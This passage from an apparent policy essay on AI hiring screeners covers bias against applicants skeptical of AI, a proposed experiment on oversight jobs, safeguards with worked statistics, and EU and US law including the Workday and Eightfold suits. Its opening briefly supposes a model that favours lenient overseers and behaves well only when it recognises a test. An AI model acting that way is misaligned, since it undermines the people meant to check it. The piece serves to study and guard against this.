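None of this evidence shows that a model intends to choose lenient overseers. A model with that aim would have the most reason to penalize skeptics who applied to oversee AI, but Mao and colleagues found the penalty in ordinary occupations and didn't test oversight jobs. The cause wouldn't change how weak a review team was, but it might change the remedy. A better job description should help if the model is imitating the job market, while a model that wanted weak overseers might behave well whenever it recognized a test.

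### An experiment with oversight jobs

A direct test would use real advertisements for evaluators, red-teamers and human raters, and for comparable jobs that don't involve overseeing AI, such as ordinary software engineering. The models should see complete applications and the employer's usual screening prompt. Researchers should test current models with reasoning on and off, and have them score applications one at a time and in pairs.

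Each application would need several versions:

- the original and a paraphrase, to measure the effect of rewording alone;
- one that expresses trust in AI and one that expresses skepticism;
- one that describes checking a model's work and finding errors, without any general opinion about AI;
- one that is equally skeptical about something else, such as suppliers' claims.

The version about suppliers would show whether the models penalize distrust of AI in particular or doubt in general. The version about checking a model's work would show whether they penalize the habit of checking, which overseers need, or only a way of talking about it. Humans should write some of the versions so that the results don't depend on how one model portrays a skeptic.

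Experienced evaluators would rate the same applications without knowing the purpose of the study. If they also preferred the trusting candidates, the model's preference might reflect a real weakness in the skeptical applications. The researchers could also remove one required qualification from some applications, as Roy and colleagues did, and compare the effect with the skeptic penalty. An employer can judge the penalty more easily if it knows, for example, that skepticism hurts a candidate half as much as lacking a required qualification.

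The most important comparison is between the penalty for skepticism in oversight jobs and the penalty in other jobs. If a model's decision differs between the trusting and skeptical versions in one pair out of ten, researchers would need about 600 pairs for each kind of job to detect a 5-point difference in the penalty. If the penalty disappeared in oversight jobs, the model would probably be responding sensibly to the advertisement. A larger penalty in those jobs would be much more worrying.

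In the last part of the experiment, real applicants would check transcripts with planted faults. The researchers would compare applicants whom the model had marked down for skepticism with equally qualified applicants whom it had not. With ten faults per person, they would need at least 30 people in each group to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%, and more if some people were much better at the task than others. Some transcripts should contain no faults, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

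## Safeguards and legal duties

Employers don't have to wait for an experiment like that, because several safeguards limit the harm even if nobody has measured which applicants a screener favors. The table estimates the work they require in the earlier example, in which a model passes 600 of 2,000 applicants. It assumes that people then spend five minutes on each of the 600 files, or 50 hours in total.

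| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Reread 100 rejections chosen at random | Nobody notices wrongful rejections | 8 hours |
| Give one rejected applicant in ten a human reading, by lottery | The same people fail everywhere | 12 hours |
| Add a model from another developer and read anyone either model passes | One model's mistakes decide the outcome | 19 hours |
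| Let the model remove only the weakest 10% | The model's preferences decide close calls | 100 hours |
| Hide the model's score until a person has scored the file | Reviewers copy the model | None if they already read whole files |
| Give 30 finalists a supervised 90-minute work sample | Written applications are weak evidence and easy to game | Up to 45 hours, plus design |
| Choose finalists who catch different faults | The team shares a blind spot | Little beyond the work sample |

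Employers need technical defenses against hidden instructions. Rewording the prompt isn't a reliable substitute, since one prompt that separated merit from attitude reduced one bias but increased another.

### Rereading a sample of rejections

Suppose a model has rejected 1,400 applicants and 1% of them, or 14 people, are strong. If someone rereads 100 of the files at random, the chance that all 14 strong applicants are among the 1,300 unread files is:

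(1300/1400) × (1299/1399) × … × (1287/1387) ≈ 0.35

The reader therefore has about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

An employer that finds no strong applicants in the sample can't conclude that the screener rejected none. If it considered 14 losses and no losses equally likely beforehand, the chance of 14 is still about 26%. The result rules out, with 95% confidence, 40 or more strong applicants among the 1,400, but in a round with only 60 strong applicants, the screener could still have rejected as many as 39 of them. Finding exactly one in the sample would suggest a total of about 14, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to more than 70.

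An employer needs to reread a sample of about 270 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14. If it keeps the same screener, it can instead reread 100 files in each of three similar hiring rounds for about the same assurance.

These figures assume the reader recognizes every strong applicant. If the reader recognizes only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one in 100 files falls to about 50%. A reader who knows the model rejected every file may also expect them all to be weak, so the employer should mix in some files that passed. The employer could take part of the sample from just below the cut-off, where mistakes are probably most common, but should draw the rest at random because a strongly biased model could put good applicants at the very bottom.

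To find out whether rejected applicants could do the job, the employer has to give some of them a work-sample test. Rereading their applications shows only whether a person would have passed them.

### Other ways past the model

If the employer advances the strong candidates it finds in its sample of rejected applicants, the sample also gives applicants a second way into the job. Suppose five employers share a screener that wrongly rejects the same six people, and each employer has a person read a random tenth of the applications it rejects. If the employers draw their samples independently, each of the six has a 41% chance of having a person read their application at least once. MATS's alternative routes found people its mentors wanted, but the most successful route was for people who had already trained under a mentor. Random selection doesn't depend on connections, though the case for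 it is so far based on arithmetic rather than trials.

Adding a second model from another developer helps less than employers might expect, because different models make many of the same mistakes. If each model passes 90% of strong candidates and the models' scores have the correlation of 0.65 used earlier, about 4% of strong candidates are rejected by both, compared with 1% if the models were independent.

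This benefit depends on reading the file of every candidate whom either model passes, which in the example means about 825 files instead of 600. A cautious employer might instead require both models to approve, but it would then wrongly reject about 16% of strong candidates, compared with 10% for one model alone.

Using the model only as a floor limits its influence much more, but the employer must have time to read every application above the floor. Suppose the model removes the weakest 200 applicants without losing anyone strong, and the employer has time to read only 600 of the other 1,800 applications. If the employer picks those 600 at random, it will read about 20 of the 60 strong ones. With the ranking in the original example, it would have read 54, and even with a ranking that had an AUC of 0.7, about 35. An employer with little time could choose 500 applications by score and 100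 by lottery.

### Hiding the score

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study largely copied a biased recommendation, and MATS's mentors saw the model's labels before they made their choices. An employer can reduce this influence by having the reviewer score a file before seeing the model's score. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this, but a reviewer can't copy a score they haven't seen. The software should keep the first score and ask for a reason if the reviewer changes it.

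It takes away much of the time saved at places like Purdue, where the coordinator mostly checked the model's work. A faster option is to hide the score for a random selection of files and compare how often reviewers agree with the model when they can and can't see the score. If agreement rises from 60% to 80% when the score is visible, about 80 files in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

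### Supervised work samples and varied teams

A supervised work sample makes impersonation and forbidden AI use harder, and it can directly test how well a candidate does the job. A test for an evaluator role could use a set of transcripts with ten planted faults and a pass mark of seven. A candidate who normally catches 80% of such faults would pass about 88% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 17% of the time. Because the test would turn away some good people, an employer with only one or two strong finalists should look at which faults each one missed as well as the score.

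These tests also take up applicants' time, and the best-qualified may be the least willing to give up an evening. Employers can lose fewer applicants by testing only finalists and paying them for longer tasks. Employers may also have to adjust the format or time limit for applicants with disabilities.

The same results can help an employer choose a team. Suppose Ana and Ben each catch the same eight faults out of ten, while Chloe catches six, including the two that Ana and Ben missed. A team of the two highest scorers, Ana and Ben, would miss two faults, while a team of Ana and Chloe would miss none.

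With only ten faults, Chloe's two extra catches could easily be luck, and an employer that relied on them might hire a weaker evaluator. A longer test for the finalists would help, especially if different people planted the faults. Nobody has shown that teams chosen this way do better at AI oversight, but the method measures the kind of variety that matters for the job, which differences in degrees or previous employers may not capture.

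### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, which places strict duties on the companies that make them and on the "deployers", such as employers, that use them. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what the high-risk category covers. Examples on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website include tools that match candidates to jobs, rank candidates or score their answers. Such tools are high-risk even when recruiters can override them.

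Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that human involvement does not affect a tool's classification under the draft guidelines. A model that removes only weak applications would therefore probably be high-risk too, because it filters candidates. Tools that organize CVs into a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt, and chatbots that help candidates improve their own CVs fall outside the hiring category. Kowalski expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

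The examples include tools for finding contractors, so the rules should cover companies that recruit freelance raters. The law firm Faegre Drinker advises that the rules may also cover American and British employers when they assess candidates in the EU. It is less clear whether they cover fellowships. The draft covers apprenticeships because they involve a formal employment relationship, which a research fellowship may not. A tool that screens fellowship applicants might instead fall under the Act's high-risk category for admission to education and vocational training.

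#### Competent overseers

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to it.

The duty to appoint competent overseers applies to every high-risk system, so it covers the person who oversees a screener and also the person who oversees, for example, a lending model. The employer may have used a screener to choose that second person. But the article doesn't specify how to establish that someone is competent. The privacy association IAPP reports that companies tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

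Six months of logs may also be too little for the audits that oversight hiring needs. An employer may need two years to learn how well its evaluators perform. To compare their performance with their original scores, it would have to plan to keep those records for longer, within the limits of data-protection law.

#### When the duties start

Employers don't have these duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

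| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Employers must support their staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025; weakened from July 27, 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | August 2, 2026, though its practical effect is unclear |
| Duties for high-risk hiring systems, including competent overseers | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

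The literacy rule is the closest thing to a competence requirement already in force, and it is weak. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the omnibus they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

A private employer may avoid the 2027 duties for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The vendor can sell more copies of the same system without new obligations. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but the omnibus doesn't mention that case. This gives vendors a reason not to update an old screener even when a newer model would be better.

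#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer's decision relies on a high-risk system and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The omnibus didn't postpone this article.

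Even so, a rejected applicant may find this right hard to use before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the omnibus postponed the rules for classifying them. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover employers that use the screeners now on sale. A court could read these provisions differently. In the meantime, the EU's general data-protection law gives applicants some rights to information about fully automated decisions.

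An explanation would help an applicant whose résumé the software had misread. It would be less useful against a hidden preference in the model, because the model's stated reasons can leave out a factor that changed its decision. An employer could therefore pass on those reasons honestly and still mislead the applicant.

The omnibus makes it easier to audit for bias, though it doesn't oblige deployers of high-risk systems to do so. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

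### American rules

The United States has no general law on AI hiring tools, but federal discrimination law applies to them as it does to any other selection method. Several states and cities have added their own rules.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgment. The employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. The law doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, although someone could use the published figures to support a discrimination claim.

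An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also requires them to tell applicants when they use AI. California's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions. They require employers to keep related records for four years and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a discrimination claim.

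Four years of records would be much more useful than six months for studying how well evaluators performed after being hired. But California's rule is meant to help people investigate discrimination, and it does not require employers to compare the scores with later performance.

### The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Two lawsuits test whether applicants can hold the vendor of a screening tool responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley argues that the vendor's software discriminated against him. His original 2023 claim alleged discrimination because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

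Mobley's case against Workday relies largely on "disparate impact", the principle that a selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. Discrimination law mainly covers employers, so he also needs a legal basis for suing their supplier. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their screening to its software.

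In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights law didn't apply to the claims before the court. The judge called this "odd" because it seemed to expose the California company to the laws of every other state instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Later that month the judge refused to dismiss the contested claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday must therefore face claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The ruling is not a finding that the software discriminated.

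The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed a collective age-discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says those classes could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The court will hear arguments on the classes in March 2027.

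In a defense relevant to algorithmic monoculture, Workday says that two different firms built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, applicants who failed everywhere may not have faced the same screener. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. Applicants can rarely find out for themselves whether AI scored them, which is a good argument for requiring employers to tell them.

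In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, Erin Kistler and another applicant argue that Eightfold, which sells software that scores candidates, produces something legally similar to a background check. Their case relies on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a related California law, which regulate companies that compile reports on people for employers, and doesn't depend on discrimination. If those laws cover Eightfold's scores, applicants would be entitled to disclosure. They would also be entitled to a copy of the report and a chance to dispute mistakes before an employer rejects them because of it. Eightfold disputes the claims.

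This theory could help candidates more quickly than a discrimination claim, since one person can point out a missing job or a wrong date without statistics on thousands of others. It would do less for someone whose record is accurate but whom the model scores lower for an unusual career, because a right to correct facts doesn't necessarily include a right to challenge how much weight they get.

### Whether the people hired can do the job

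Most of this law protects applicants from discrimination or from decisions they can't understand, but these protections sometimes help oversight too. For instance, the bias against older candidates that Bone and colleagues found could be unlawful as well as harmful to a safety team.

A screener can comply with discrimination law and still choose poor overseers. Distrust of AI isn't generally a protected characteristic, so using a model to reject every skeptic would usually be lawful unless this also excluded a protected group. Under American law, employers must justify a test as job-related mainly after someone shows that it disadvantages such a group. If a screener rejected good evaluators of every race, sex and age at the same rate, nobody would have much reason to check whether it predicted performance.

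Employers can seek variety by choosing people who find different faults or have worked in different fields, but US law generally bars them from choosing someone because of race or sex to balance a team. The plaintiffs suing the FAA accuse it of doing something close to that.

EU law addresses ability more directly. From December 2027, makers of high-risk systems will have to meet accuracy requirements, but a vendor could measure a hiring tool's accuracy by how often it agrees with past recruiters rather than by how well candidates perform in the job. The AI Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to appoint competent people to oversee them, but this duty doesn't cover the researchers, red-teamers and raters who work on a model before its release.

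The closest European rules for developers' own staff are in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that developers who sign the code must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer could meet these requirements and still appoint someone who is bad at noticing faults.

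Employers can go further than the law requires by giving overseers a supervised test with planted faults before appointing them, and repeating it when the AI system changes. The results will be much better evidence of competence than an organizational chart.
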